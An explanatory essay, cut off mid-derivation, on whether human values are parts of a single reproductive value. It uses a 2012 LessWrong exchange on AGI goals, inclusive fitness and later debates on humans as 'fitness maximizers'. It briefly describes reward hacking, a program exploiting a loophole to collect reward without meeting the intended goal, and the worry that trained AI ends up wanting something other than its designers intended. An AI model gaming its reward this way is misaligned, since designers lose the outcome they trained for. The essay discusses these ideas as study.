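# Are human values parts of one reproductive value, and could general-purpose mental modules produce them?

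## The argument and its terms

People want many things for their own sake, including company, jokes, good food and their children's welfare. The standard explanation in evolutionary biology is that ancestors who had these wants left more descendants than ancestors who lacked them. Some people go further and conclude that all human values are parts of a single value, reproduction. Others think that human values are one of a huge number of possible sets, and that an intelligent being with a different history could just as easily have wanted something humans find absurd.

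The question is still under discussion. Heylighen (2026) argued in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that natural selection gave living things a value system aimed at maximising their fitness. He concluded that today's language models have no goals of their own because they have no such history.

### The exchange

Both views appear very briefly in the reader comments under *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a written debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine whose abilities are at least as broad as a human mind's. At the time, Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of such machines, and Ben Goertzel chaired Novamente, a company trying to build one.

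Goertzel had long defined intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments. Under that definition, the content of the goal doesn't matter. His example was a system that reshapes every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He found the definition useful and worked with it, but he also felt that the Mickey Mouse goal is in some sense "stupid", out of harmony with the cosmos, and he wanted an account of intelligence that would explain why.

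Muehlhauser replied the next day that he did not know what this could mean. He argued that if a universe full of Mickey Mouse images best satisfies an agent's preferences, it is intelligent for that agent to make them. The goal is stupid only by the standard of someone else's goals, and humans would intuitively find it stupid whether or not their intuition was informative about other minds. In March, Goertzel offered a rough proposal that a system free to revise its goals as it gained experience would be very unlikely to arrive at this one. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument, and Muehlhauser did not pursue the subject.

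The readers did not. One of them guessed that Goertzel meant such a goal would not evolve, because it does nothing to help the AI that has it survive or copy itself. Another reader defended Goertzel more directly, arguing first from physics that turning all matter into water, say, would mean pulling apart neutron stars, and that the water would not even stay water. The defender's second argument was about the structure of minds. Goertzel, as the defender remembered it, thinks of the human brain as a kludge, a collection of modules that think different kinds of thoughts and happen to sit in one skull. If general intelligence is just a rich enough combination of such modules, the defender argued, it would be "just bizarre" to combine a social module with modules for three-dimensional physics, calculus, vision and language and get something that venerates Mickey Mouse shapes.

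Someone else questioned this, asking whether it was any less bizarre to combine modules that would work for any goal and get something that values humour, cute kittens, friendship and movies. The questioner concluded that exactly the values humans have are as contingent as a broad class of other values, and no more special.

The defender answered that human values are "fragmentary subvalues of one value", as one would expect from modules that each contribute to reproduction in a different way. The defender thought it would be bizarre for a heap of different modules to have a single, overriding value. The defender allowed "make more of myself" as a possible exception, but partly withdrew it because the modules would probably implement subvalues for that end rather than the end itself as an explicit value. The defender still considered it special as a single value, unlike Mickey Mouse faces.

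### Wanting, selection and reward

The argument conflates several things that philosophers and biologists distinguish, starting with final and instrumental values. An agent has a final value when it wants a thing for its own sake, and an instrumental value when it wants a thing because it helps to get something else. Someone who saves up for a train ticket to visit an old friend values the money instrumentally and, usually, the friend's company finally. A rough test is whether the agent would still want the thing if it led to nothing else. People value many things in both ways. For example, a person can run for the sake of their heart and also because they like running.

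In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), the two men argued over an extreme case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligence that "places final value on nothing but calculating the decimals of pi". Such a machine might want more computers, but only instrumentally. The Mickey Mouse goal is a final value of the same kind, and this is why Muehlhauser could make no sense of calling it stupid. An agent can choose its means well or badly. It is much less clear what it would be to choose a final value badly, unless one judges it by another final value. (Goertzel doubted that a real superintelligence would keep a goal like either of these.)

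Natural selection occurs whenever individuals differ in some trait, offspring tend to inherit the trait, and the trait affects how many offspring an individual leaves. Heylighen uses the example of an animal that spits out a bitter berry. If bitter berries are often poisonous, animals that recoil from the taste survive more often and leave more young, who inherit the recoil, and after enough generations nearly every animal has it. Biologists call a trait that exists for this sort of reason an adaptation. The animals don't have to know anything about poison or care how many descendants they have. Heylighen calls the taste a "vicarious selector", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell, because it selects against a harmful action inside the animal before the poison can kill it.

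The defender spoke loosely of "reproduction" and of making more of oneself. Biologists have a more exact quantity for this, and it is not simply the number of an individual's children, because an individual also affects how many children its relatives have and those relatives carry many of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton called his measure inclusive fitness. As Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, set it out, one begins with the number of offspring an individual would have had without social interactions. One then adds every effect of the individual on anybody's number of offspring, its own included, and weights each effect by relatedness:

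$$W_i = w_i + \sum_j r_{ij}\, e_{ij}$$

Here $w_i$ is the baseline for individual $i$, $e_{ij}$ is the change $i$ causes in the number of offspring of individual $j$, and $r_{ij}$ is the relatedness between them. Relatedness is 1 to oneself, ordinarily one half to a full sibling, and 0 to a random member of the population. The sum excludes what others do for $i$, because that already counts towards the helpers' inclusive fitness.

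From this comes Hamilton's rule. A trait that costs its bearer $c$ offspring and gives a relative $b$ more will spread if

$$rb - c > 0$$

Suppose that a bird gives up one chick of its own in order to help its full sister raise three more. Then $rb - c$ is $0.5 \times 3 - 1 = 0.5$, and the tendency to help spreads. If the bird did the same for a half-sister, with a relatedness of a quarter, the result would be $0.25 \times 3 - 1 = -0.25$, and the tendency would die out. So an animal that never breeds can still have high inclusive fitness, and "make more of myself" is best read as "make more copies of my genes, in whatever bodies they sit". That is the sense in which the defender's single value is a reproductive value. (Demographers use the same phrase for something else, the expected contribution of an individual of a given age to future generations.)

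Hamilton argued that natural selection should make organisms look as if they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness. According to *The inclusive fitness controversy*, his successors regard it as the design objective of social adaptation, the end towards which all such adaptation tends. It is the closest thing in biology to the defender's "one value". However, calculating it as a simple sum assumes that the effects of different individuals add up, and often they don't. If two hunters together catch more than twice what one catches alone, it is unclear how much of the surplus to credit to each. Levin and Grafen concede this to the critics and defend inclusive fitness as an approximation that students of animal behaviour could hardly work without. They also keep Hamilton's qualification that organisms look "as if" they were trying to maximise it. An organism can look designed to maximise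 a quantity without having any attitude towards that quantity.

Finally, a reward signal is the internal score a learning system uses to learn what to seek and what to avoid. A program that learns a video game by reinforcement learning receives a number whenever the game goes well, and training makes the moves that led to it more likely. Similarly, the sweetness of a ripe fruit makes an animal more likely to return to the same tree. Natural selection acts over generations through who leaves descendants, whereas reward changes what one individual does within its lifetime. Selection can shape a reward signal, as it presumably shaped the taste for sweetness, but the animal's reward is the sweetness, not reproductive success. In machine learning, the designer supplies the signal, which sometimes doesn't match the designer's goal. Heylighen describes the result, which researchers call reward hacking,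 as the program finding a loophole that brings in the reward without achieving the intended goal.

### Five claims in three comments

With these terms in hand, one can pull the exchange apart into five claims.

1. Origin: each human value exists because it helped ancestors to reproduce. People like having friends, for instance, because ancestors who made friends left more descendants than loners did.
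2. Unity: human values taken together are one value. Humour, kittens, friendship and films are fragments of reproduction.
3. Plurality: a mind made of many modules ends up with many values and not with a single overriding one.
4. Generation: modules that would be useful for any goal could, by themselves, produce values like the human ones.
5. Contingency: human values are not special. They could easily have been different, and a broad class of other possible sets stands on the same footing.

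The defender holds the origin, unity and plurality claims. The questioner asserts the contingency claim outright and presupposes the generation claim by describing a human being as the result of assembling modules that would work for any goal.

Someone can accept some of these claims and reject the rest. Origin is about why people came to have the wants they have, while unity is about what those wants are now. A company might make locks, bicycles and pianos all for profit, but that would not settle whether they are in any sense one product. The questioner could also accept origin in full and still hold contingency, arguing that selection working on other animals in other surroundings would have produced other wants. Generation would give contingency some support, since modules that fit any goal do not seem to favour the human set of wants over other sets, but contingency could be true even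 if generation were false.

The defender says both that human values are one and that a modular mind has many, and these claims seem to contradict each other. The remark about "make more of myself" suggests how the defender would reconcile them. The many values are what a person actually wants, and the one value is the purpose of all that wanting. Whether this reconciliation works depends on what a subvalue is. It could be a part of the larger value, a means to it, or just something that exists because it once promoted that value.

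The claims also serve different purposes in the original argument about machines. The defender needs plurality to cast doubt on an AGI with one absurd goal. If modular minds don't end up with single values, a machine built out of modules should not end up valuing only Mickey Mouse. The defender uses origin and unity to explain why humans are not a counterexample. The questioner needs contingency to argue that such an AGI is possible. If the human set of values is one of very many that a capable mind could have, a goal's looking bizarre to humans is poor evidence that no mind will have it.

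### Two kinds of module

The two sides disagree partly about what "module" means. The questioner means a task-general part of a mind, one that would be useful whatever its owner wanted. Vision is an example, since a creature that loves kittens and a creature that loves paperclips both need to see where things are. The defender, at least by the time of the reply, means a part that exists because it contributed to reproduction in some particular way.

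The defender's usage was probably the more familiar one on LessWrong, the discussion site about human rationality where Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue appeared. The essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces the site's founding texts to the "evolved modularity" view of the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. On that view, the mind consists of specialised mechanisms, each a solution to a specific problem that our ancestors faced. Another commenter on the dialogue similarly described brains as learning algorithms plus specialised modules for tricky game-theory problems, and counted love among the results.

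The two meanings overlap only partly, because one concerns where a module came from and the other what it is useful for. Vision fits both, since it helped ancestors to reproduce and would serve almost any goal. The recoil from bitter berries fits only the defender's meaning, because selection produced it but it already favours some outcomes over others. A module for calculus, if people have one, fits only the questioner's meaning. It would be useful for many purposes, but calculus is only a few centuries old, far too young for selection to have built a mechanism for it.

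The defender seems to have changed what "modules" means during the exchange. The opening list (physics, calculus, social, vision, language) reads mostly like a list of task-general modules, and the questioner took it as one. In the reply, however, the modules "each contribute to reproduction in a different way". It is not very surprising that a mind made of reproductive modules cares about friends, but nothing about task-general modules would obviously make a mind care about friends or Mickey Mouse. Each commenter may be right about the modules they had in mind.

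Even once the word is clear, how far the parts of a human brain supply wants as well as skills is a question of fact. The label "social module" can easily hide the difference because it covers both working out what other people believe and will do next, which is a skill, and enjoying their company, which is a want. A swindler needs the skill as much as a friend does but doesn't need the want.

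## What it means for a value to serve reproduction

The defender in the 2012 exchange called humour, friendship and the other values "subvalues" of reproduction. The strength of this claim depends on what "subvalue" means, and it could mean at least four things.

A subvalue could be a means that the person chooses. A king who marries to get an heir values the marriage as a means, and he loses interest in it if he learns that his bride cannot have children. A subvalue could also be a logical part of the larger value, the way each stamp is part of a complete collection. Buying a stamp gives the collector part of the collection immediately, rather than causing that part to appear later. Biologists would more naturally think of function. Pumping is the function of hearts because hearts exist today as a result of the pumping that ancestral hearts did. A want has a reproductive function in the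 same sense if people have it because it led their ancestors to leave more descendants. The weakest possibility is that the subvalue merely correlates with reproduction, as a heart's thump reliably accompanies its pumping but isn't the reason animals have hearts.

The unity claim, that human values are all one value, requires the other values to be means to reproduction or parts of it. Friendship and reproduction, for example, would be one value in a straightforward sense if people made friends in order to leave descendants, or if having a friend were part of what leaving descendants consists in. The origin claim, that each value exists because it helped ancestors to reproduce, requires only that each value have the function of aiding reproduction.

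### Two meanings of "because"

In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of 25 August. One answer is that the shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass then triggered its departure. Another is that warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so the birds alive today descend from birds that left in time. Mayr called the triggers and the machinery inside the bird proximate causes, and the evolutionary history the ultimate cause. Two years later the ethologist Niko Tinbergen divided the question into four, asking what mechanism produces a behaviour, how the behaviour develops during an individual's life, what it contributes to survival and reproduction, and how it evolved from the behaviour of earlier species.

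These answers are compatible. Someone eats cake because it tastes sweet, and it tastes sweet to humans because ancestors who sought out sugar got more calories. The ultimate cause shouldn't be mistaken for the person's motive, since people can eat cake without secretly wanting descendants, just as the warbler migrates without thinking about January.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, popularised the distinction between executing adaptations and maximising fitness in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). A fitness-maximiser would estimate how each option affects the spread of its genes and choose the best one. An adaptation-executer acts on its inherited dispositions, whether or not they still help spread its genes. Human taste buds fit a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, but people still rely on them now that chocolate is cheap.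 The two kinds of creature might have behaved much alike in the ancestral world, but they behave differently when their surroundings change.

A commenter on Nate Soares's essay *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) recalled that before the 1980s researchers often modelled animals as if they were maximising inclusive fitness, though few thought animals decided this way. Cosmides and Tooby then replaced this model with one of specialised mechanisms that respond to particular things such as food, mates and kin. In *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, Tooby and Cosmides (2015) argue that the mind could solve our ancestors' problems only if selection built concepts of such things into it. Their examples include "food", "my child", "cheater", "snake" and "friend", but not "fitness".

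Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) applies this to human wants. An animal can notice that an apple tastes good, but it cannot work out that sugary food in autumn becomes fat, which will carry it through the winter so that it can mate in spring. So selection produced brains that find immediate things rewarding in themselves, including eating, forming alliances and having sex. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of these rewards. They could hardly have planned for inclusive fitness, a concept nobody had before the twentieth century. Yudkowsky writes that a single criterion "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". This is close to the defender's talk of fragments, but Yudkowsky concludes that people want the shards and that hardly anybody wants inclusive fitness itself.

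### Sugar, contraception, adoption and sperm donation

The taste for sugar is the easiest case. Babies have it before they have any beliefs about descendants, and adults who know that sweets are bad for them still like sweets, so the taste isn't a means people chose for having descendants. Eating a sweet isn't part of having descendants either. But the taste very probably does have a reproductive function, because sweetness in wild food is a sign of calories. It is more than a correlate of fitness. Yudkowsky describes the old rewards as things that "correlated" with fitness, but here the correlate was sugar in the diet, and the taste for sugar spread because of that correlation. A trait also keeps its function when it fails to perform it. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping, and the pleasure of a diet drink still has the function of securing calories, although the drink contains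 none.

The desire for sex also has a reproductive function, but the use of contraception shows that people mostly don't want sex as a means to reproduction. A disposition to space births could have a reproductive function too. Suppose a forager who bears eight children can raise a quarter of them, while one who bears five can raise three-fifths. The first raises two children and the second raises three. A couple who use contraception to space births may therefore end up with more descendants. A couple's values clearly depart from fitness when they know they could raise another child but would rather travel.

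Adopting an unrelated child fails Hamilton's rule because relatedness is zero, so $rb - c$ equals $-c$ however much the child gains. Adopting an orphaned niece might pass, since her relatedness is a quarter. Adoptive parents aren't using the child as a means to descendants, and raising it isn't part of having genetic descendants either. Yet they probably feel the same tenderness that has a reproductive function in other parents. A mechanism that responds to a small, dependent child in the house will also respond to an adopted one, because it doesn't detect DNA. Soares makes a similar point about people's own children. He expects that if the children could move from flesh to silicon and leave their genomes behind, few parents would think nearly everything of value had been lost.

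Sperm donation is an example of the opposite mismatch. A man can father a number of children in a few hours while other people raise them. If men had reproduction as a final value, they would compete to donate and would pay to do it. They rarely show much interest, as TekhneMakre, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, pointed out in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written debate with the AI writer Jacob Cannell. Our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection could not have given men a specific desire to donate to them. Cannell had already noted that some men go to great lengths to donate unpaid, and that a few have committed crimes to do it. A man who donates in order to have many descendants has chosen donation as a means, and each child is part of what he wants, whereas a man who donates for the money may leave just as many descendants without wanting any.

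The unity claim is true of a few people. For nearly everybody else, it fails on both of the readings that would support it. Their values share only a kind of function, which is the origin claim again. The sum that defines inclusive fitness doesn't support unity either, because its terms, including each effect on a relative's offspring, are numbers of offspring and not values. A good joke may change those numbers, but a hard winter may too, so changing them is not enough to make something part of reproduction.

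### Whether an origin is a reason to change

If someone accepts that they love their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants, should they love them any differently? Yudkowsky's reply at the end of *Thou Art Godshatter* is "So what?" He finds a life spent maximising fitness dull by the standard of his tastes for novelty and complexity, and readily admits that those tastes also came from selection. A commenter on *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a rebuttal of Soares that its author later marked as deprecated, argued that selection may have made parents care about their children without becoming their reason to care.

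This seems right for final values. Muehlhauser's point about Mickey Mouse was that a goal can look stupid only by the standard of another goal. Likewise, a reason to give up a goal has to come from another goal. A fact about our ancestors can give us such a reason only through a goal we have. For example, if people learn that the taste for sugar evolved under near-starvation, their desire to stay healthy gives them a good reason to stop trusting that taste. It would be very strange for them to conclude instead that they should eat sugar only when doing so helps them reproduce.

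People sometimes disown a want when they learn where it came from. A man who traces his craving for an expensive watch to an advertisement may well drop it, probably because he minds being manipulated or sees that he had believed something false about the watch. Natural selection differs from an advertiser because it is not an agent and did not overrule the wants of an earlier self. An evolutionary origin may be more of a problem for moral beliefs than for tastes, since a belief can be false, and philosophers disagree about whether it undermines moral beliefs.

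### Do humans pursue fitness at all?

By 2022 people were arguing about human fitness mainly because of what it might imply for AI. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used human evolution as his example of a process that selects hard for one thing and produces minds that want other things. He feared that training an AI to pursue human goals would likewise produce an AI that wanted something else. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* he separated this worry, which he expected people to dispute, from the claim that humans don't literally optimise for inclusive fitness, which he hoped was uncontroversial.

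Soares's evidence is a pair of imaginary offers. In one, a stranger proposes to remove your enjoyment of beautiful sights and install a module that serves the same reproductive function better, while making sure you stay just as attractive to mates. In the other, you die at once, and something made of your atoms spends its existence spreading your genes. A fitness maximiser should welcome the second offer. Most people would find it horrible, for reasons unrelated to how many descendants they would have. Answers to hypothetical questions are imperfect evidence, because a creature that did pursue fitness would also have reason to refuse brain surgery from strangers. But it would refuse in order to protect its fitness, and people can check whether that is their own reason. Soares also grants that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, since selection would probably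 have made it already.

Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) replied that this is the wrong thing to look at. He measures success by the number of copies of the genes that define humans, which he puts at more than ten thousand times what one would expect for a typical great ape species. By that measure, failure would have been a species becoming too clever to reproduce and dying out. He knows of no ruined cities left by such a species, though he admits that our existence biases the sample. The absence of ruins also isn't strong evidence, because only one technological species is on record.

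In the debate with TekhneMakre, Cannell stated his argument more formally. Let $B$ be whatever human brains aim at and $E$ be the evolutionary score of a state of the world. People have reshaped the world according to $B$ for about ten thousand years, and the result scores very high on $E$. He concluded that any mismatch between $B$ and $E$ had small effects.

That doesn't follow without knowing how high $E$ could have gone. An investor whose money has doubled may still have missed a tenfold gain, so TekhneMakre wanted to compare what people have achieved with what they could achieve if they were trying. A high score is also weak evidence about motives. One commenter who sided with Cannell proposed measuring success by a species' total body mass, and conceded that cattle beat humans on this measure because people breed them for food. Nobody would explain the success of cattle by what cattle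 want. TekhneMakre thinks human numbers have a similar explanation. People developed technology for all sorts of purposes, technology gave them power over their surroundings, and for the time being there are more people. Cannell objected that "for the time being" assumes a future collapse that nobody has observed.

TekhneMakre also rejected the score itself. Selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, which is different from increasing their number. His example was a gene A that helps its carriers a little and harms everyone else's reproduction along with their own. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that individuals leave one surviving offspring each, that carriers of A leave 0.05 more than non-carriers, and that everyone would leave 0.2 fewer if the whole population carried A. If $p$ is the fraction that carries it, the average numbers of offspring are

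$$w_{\text{carrier}} = 1.05 - 0.2p, \qquad w_{\text{non-carrier}} = 1 - 0.2p$$

Carriers leave 0.05 more offspring than non-carriers whatever $p$ is, so A spreads to everyone. Each individual then leaves 0.85 offspring, so the population shrinks by 15 per cent a generation. Something like this happens in nature. Kaj Sotala's *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) repeats a textbook example of bushes that evolve trunks and shade out their neighbours. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and bear less fruit than the bushes did.

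Cannell answered that selection also acts on whole populations, since a gene that wipes out its species dies out too. TekhneMakre thought that competition within the species accounted for nearly all the selection that shaped humans, which is also the more common view among biologists. However, his measure can only compare people with one another. Shares always add up to one, so humanity as a whole can neither succeed nor fail by this measure, and its growth to eight billion people doesn't count as success.

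Soares and TekhneMakre ask what a person is trying to do, while Cannell mostly asks about the outcome, so they are partly answering different questions. For Cannell's purposes, it doesn't matter whether somebody left no children by choice or by accident. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* noted that human genes have made a great many copies of themselves without people having to share any such aim. If so, Cannell can be right about how many copies human genes have made even if Soares is right about people's motives, and only the motives bear on whether human values are parts of one reproductive value.

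Cannell also cites the old nobility's talk of bloodlines and the command to be fruitful and multiply as signs that some people have consciously pursued something like fitness. Some have surely wanted a dynasty, but a dynasty isn't quite the same as copies of one's genes. The Roman emperor Nerva, for example, secured his succession by adopting Trajan, who was not related to him.

TekhneMakre eventually stopped saying that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution doesn't plan and has no goals for the long-run future that humans could be misaligned with. He proposed "selection-misaligned" for an agent that was produced by strong selection for one thing and tries to achieve another. This change also damages the defender's view, because if reproduction was never anybody's goal, it is hard to see how it could be the one value that human values are fragments of.

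Sotala goes further and doubts that selection even had a single target. Suppose that a breeder likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene for paleness, 48 carry one and 16 carry none. The breeder picks all of the first group, three-quarters of the second and half of the third to breed. If each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies of the gene, pale or dark, the pale version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and the fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeding favoured it. Sotala thinks natural selection is similar, except that the favoured trait keeps changing. Factory soot made dark moths fitter in English cities, and cleaner air later reversed this.

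A commenter replied that something does stay constant in the natural case, because the favoured colour changes precisely when a different colour helps moths survive and reproduce. This is a fair defence of the origin claim, but it shows that reproduction is the common explanation of many traits, not that it is their common aim.

Sotala also disputes the familiar story that people had children because they wanted sex, until contraception broke the link. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraceptives, often by killing or abandoning newborns. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, anthropologists counted 54 infanticides in 141 births. The desire for sex was therefore never enough to ensure that people raised children. In Sotala's account, people have always wanted to have sex, to have children, and to look after children, including other people's. They want each of these for its own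 sake, and these desires compete with others, such as the desire to make art. He cites a 2022 survey in which 22 per cent of respondents neither had nor wanted children, which leaves a large majority who had or wanted them. The critics accept that these drives persist, but point out that they now produce fewer children. We would expect both observations if humans are executors of adaptations.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the evolutionary analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In reply, the post *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to treating genes as molecules. If selection favoured making more copies of a molecule, it argues, animals would fill their cells with spare DNA, which would burden them little, but they don't. On the post's view, organisms pass on traits, and most people want there to be future people much like themselves. It concludes that most people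 do want their genes to spread, and that humans are therefore "somewhat" aligned with selection.

The point about molecules is sound and weakens Soares's question about silicon children, who might keep their parents' traits. But the conclusion goes too far. Yudkowsky explained in *Thou Art Godshatter* that relatedness concerns the genetic variants that differ between members of a population. Practically every human has the genes for two legs and language, so wanting humans to exist in a thousand years doesn't favor one's own variants over a stranger's. The post's author also doubts that a stronger urge to reproduce would have produced a larger population. A commenter objected that nobody could measure this, while anyone can see that people have far more babies than chance would produce and far fewer than they could. The author replied that a stronger urge might well have left fewer people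 alive in 2026, because people would have put less effort into everything else that keeps children alive.

### Wants that reproduction may not explain

The best-known critics of the origin claim are Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who in 1979 compared many biological traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that appear wherever a dome rests on rounded arches. The mosaics in St Mark's fit these spaces so well that the spaces can seem to be the purpose of the design, but they are a by-product of the arches. A trait can be a by-product in the same way, and Gould and Lewontin complained that when biologists lost one story about a trait's usefulness, they made up another. Soares's imaginary offer contains such a story, that enjoying scenery once led people to settle in safe places with plenty of food. That may be true, but the enjoyment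 may instead be a by-product of having good eyes and liking novelty.

Evolutionary psychologists accept by-products in principle. Tooby and Cosmides count fashions, aristocracies and religions among the by-products of evolved mechanisms. If a love of organ music came about in a similar way, it is at most a result of other traits that exist because their bearers left more descendants, and does not itself exist for that reason.

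Runaway sexual selection is a stranger objection. The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher proposed that females with a taste for long tails, say, will mate with long-tailed males. Their offspring tend to inherit both the genes for the tail and the genes for the taste, so the two come to travel together. Long-tailed males then father more young because females like them, and the taste spreads along with the tail. In Russell Lande's mathematical version of 1981, the change in the average preference over a generation is

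$$\Delta \bar{y} = \tfrac{1}{2} B \beta$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of selection on the male's tail and $B$ is the genetic covariance between tail and taste. The half is there because only males have the tail. Nothing in the formula represents any benefit to a female from having the taste, which spreads purely because of the company it keeps. This is a real example of a want that is only a correlate of reproductive success. The process could equally have started from short tails, so an origin of this kind does little to explain why the want has the content it has. Some evolutionary psychologists have suggested that human tastes in art and wit arose through sexual selection, but the evidence for a runaway process in humans is thin.

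Culture is the most serious difficulty. In *Cultural Incentive Learning*, Rigoli and Lennon (2025) distinguish a decision-maker's knowledge of means, or what leads to what, from knowledge of ends, or how good each outcome is in itself. For example, a child may know that opening the fridge leads to chocolate nine times in ten, and may rate chocolate at 10 and being in the kitchen at 0. They take some ends to be innate, such as food and avoiding pain, and argue that people acquire many others.

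In one experiment that Rigoli and Lennon cite, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The researchers then put the rats off sugar water by giving it to them with a chemical that made them sick. The rats still pressed a lever that brought them nothing but the cue. If they had valued the cue only as a means to sugar water, they should have lost interest. In another experiment, the offer of a plastic disc did not make children aged three to five work better until they had watched other children being given discs. Rigoli and Lennon infer that the children had copied an end from their peers. That inference is weaker than the one about the rats, because the children may have thought the discs were useful for something. Rigoli and Lennon raise the same doubt about a person who copies a prestigious person's haircut, since the copier may like the haircut itself or only want the prestige.

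Their historical example is the medieval French serf, who learns from the lord's punishments to value obedience for its own sake. After the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, the surviving peasants had more bargaining power, and according to some historians they came to value freedom and autonomy. If their values did change within decades, genetic selection cannot have caused the change.

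Rigoli and Lennon do think that the ways people learn values have evolutionary functions. Treating a reliable sign of food as good in itself saves the effort of working out the connection every time, but leads to error when the connection breaks. Copying other people's ends gives a person the benefit of their experience and makes cooperation easier. Tooby and Cosmides would add that culture is itself a product of evolved programs, so explaining a value by learning is compatible with explaining it by evolution. They are right that something evolved has to do the learning, but the local inputs to evolved programs also help cause the values people end up with. An answer to the LessWrong question *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* argues that even people with identical reward circuitry would end up with very different values, because they would have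 been rewarded for different things. Similarly, humans probably evolved a capacity for language, but it doesn't follow that the Finnish word for bread exists because it helped the ancestors of Finns to reproduce.

The claim about origins is therefore more secure for the mental machinery than for the particular wants it produces. Some of those wants work against reproduction. Rigoli and Lennon note that a custom can die out because it stops its followers from having heirs, but a custom can also spread by persuasion. Monks and nuns have no children to inherit the ideal of celibacy, but monastic orders have lasted for many centuries by recruiting the children of others.

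## Why selection builds many values instead of one

The defender doubted that a mind would ever venerate Mickey Mouse shapes, partly because a mind made of many modules seemed bound to end up with many values. Humans do have many values, but it isn't obvious why. A creature that wanted only descendants, and worked out from this when to eat, whom to befriend and when to run away, would never eat chocolates that were bad for it. One might expect such a creature to have outbred those with many separate wants. Yudkowsky's answer was that our ancestors couldn't work out that eating an apple would help them have grandchildren. People can work this out now, but they still have many separate wants.

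In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) showed that an agent that fully understands cause and effect does strictly better if it wants only the largest expected number of descendants. Wanting food or sex for its own sake becomes useful when the agent's understanding is faulty, because selection can adjust a want much more easily than it can supply the missing knowledge.

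### A liking in place of a belief

Suppose that sweet food was good for an animal in 90 per cent of the environments its ancestors lived in, and harmful in the rest. Suppose also that the animal's own evidence, such as the smell of the fruit or the health of its neighbours, correctly indicates whether the food is good 60 per cent of the time. An animal that simply likes sweet food and always eats it will be right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for one that follows its evidence.

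If the world changes so that sweet food is good in only 20 per cent of environments, the animal with a liking for sweet food is right 20 per cent of the time, while the animal that follows its evidence is still right 60 per cent of the time.

An animal that correctly believed that 90 per cent of sweet food was good would have done just as well in the old world as the animal that liked sweetness. It would start with odds of 9 to 1 that a sweet food is good. Evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so a bad sign only lowers them to 6 to 1. The animal should therefore eat every time, and it would be right 90 per cent of the time without needing to enjoy sweetness. So the argument for the liking depends on selection being unable to supply the belief.

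| Animal | Sweet food good in 90% of environments | Sweet food good in 20% of environments |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its own evidence | 60% right | 60% right |
| Likes sweet food and always eats it | 90% right | 20% right |
| Knows the current odds and weighs its evidence | 90% right | 80% right |
| Believes the old odds and weighs its evidence | 90% right | 20% right |

At first, an animal that inherits a belief in the old odds is no safer than one that inherits a liking, because both go on eating. But the animal with the belief can learn from its own surroundings, while the one with the fixed liking never stops eating. Suppose the first animal keeps getting independent signs that are each right 60 per cent of the time. Each extra bad sign then shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, so the animal should stop eating once the bad signs outnumber the good ones by six, because 1.5 to the sixth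 power is about 11, which outweighs the old odds of 9 to 1. This takes about thirty signs on average.

Selection can shape tastes more easily than it can supply the beliefs needed to replace them. Samuelson and Swinkels use carrots as an example. If some individuals like carrots a little more than others do, the ones whose taste works out best leave more young, however many steps link carrots to healthy young. To supply the matching beliefs, selection would have to build in facts about vitamin A, what it does in the body, and how that affects births. They point out that a couple of dozen pages can describe basic grammar, of which people seem to have some inborn knowledge, while a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would run to thousands and would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do.

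Individuals can't easily learn such facts for themselves either. Samuelson and Swinkels cite the economist Arthur Robson's argument that someone who cared only about descendants would have too small a sample to learn from. A woman who eats three meals a day for thirty years eats more than 30,000 meals but gives birth only a handful of times, with thousands of different meals before each birth.

This argument is persuasive about vitamin A but less so about sweetness. "Sweet things are nourishing" is a short piece of information, and it isn't clear why it would be harder for selection to build in than a taste. Still, people go on enjoying diet drinks after learning from the label that they aren't nourishing, so at least part of what people inherited is a liking for sweetness.

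### How strong a want should be

The model contains a single decision. An agent can accept an option, such as a chance to eat, or reject it. If it accepts, it succeeds with probability $p$, where success means surviving long enough to reproduce. If it rejects, it succeeds with probability $q$. The agent doesn't observe these probabilities directly. It gets a signal about each, $s_p$ and $s_q$, and turns both signals into estimates using the same rule, $\phi$. It values success at 1 and the act of accepting at $y$, so it accepts whenever

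$$y + \delta > 0, \qquad \delta = \phi(s_p) - \phi(s_q)$$

Here $\delta$ is how much better the agent thinks accepting is. How much better it really is can be written as $\Delta = p - q$. Selection favours the value of $y$ that leads to the most successes, and Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this value satisfies

$$E[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

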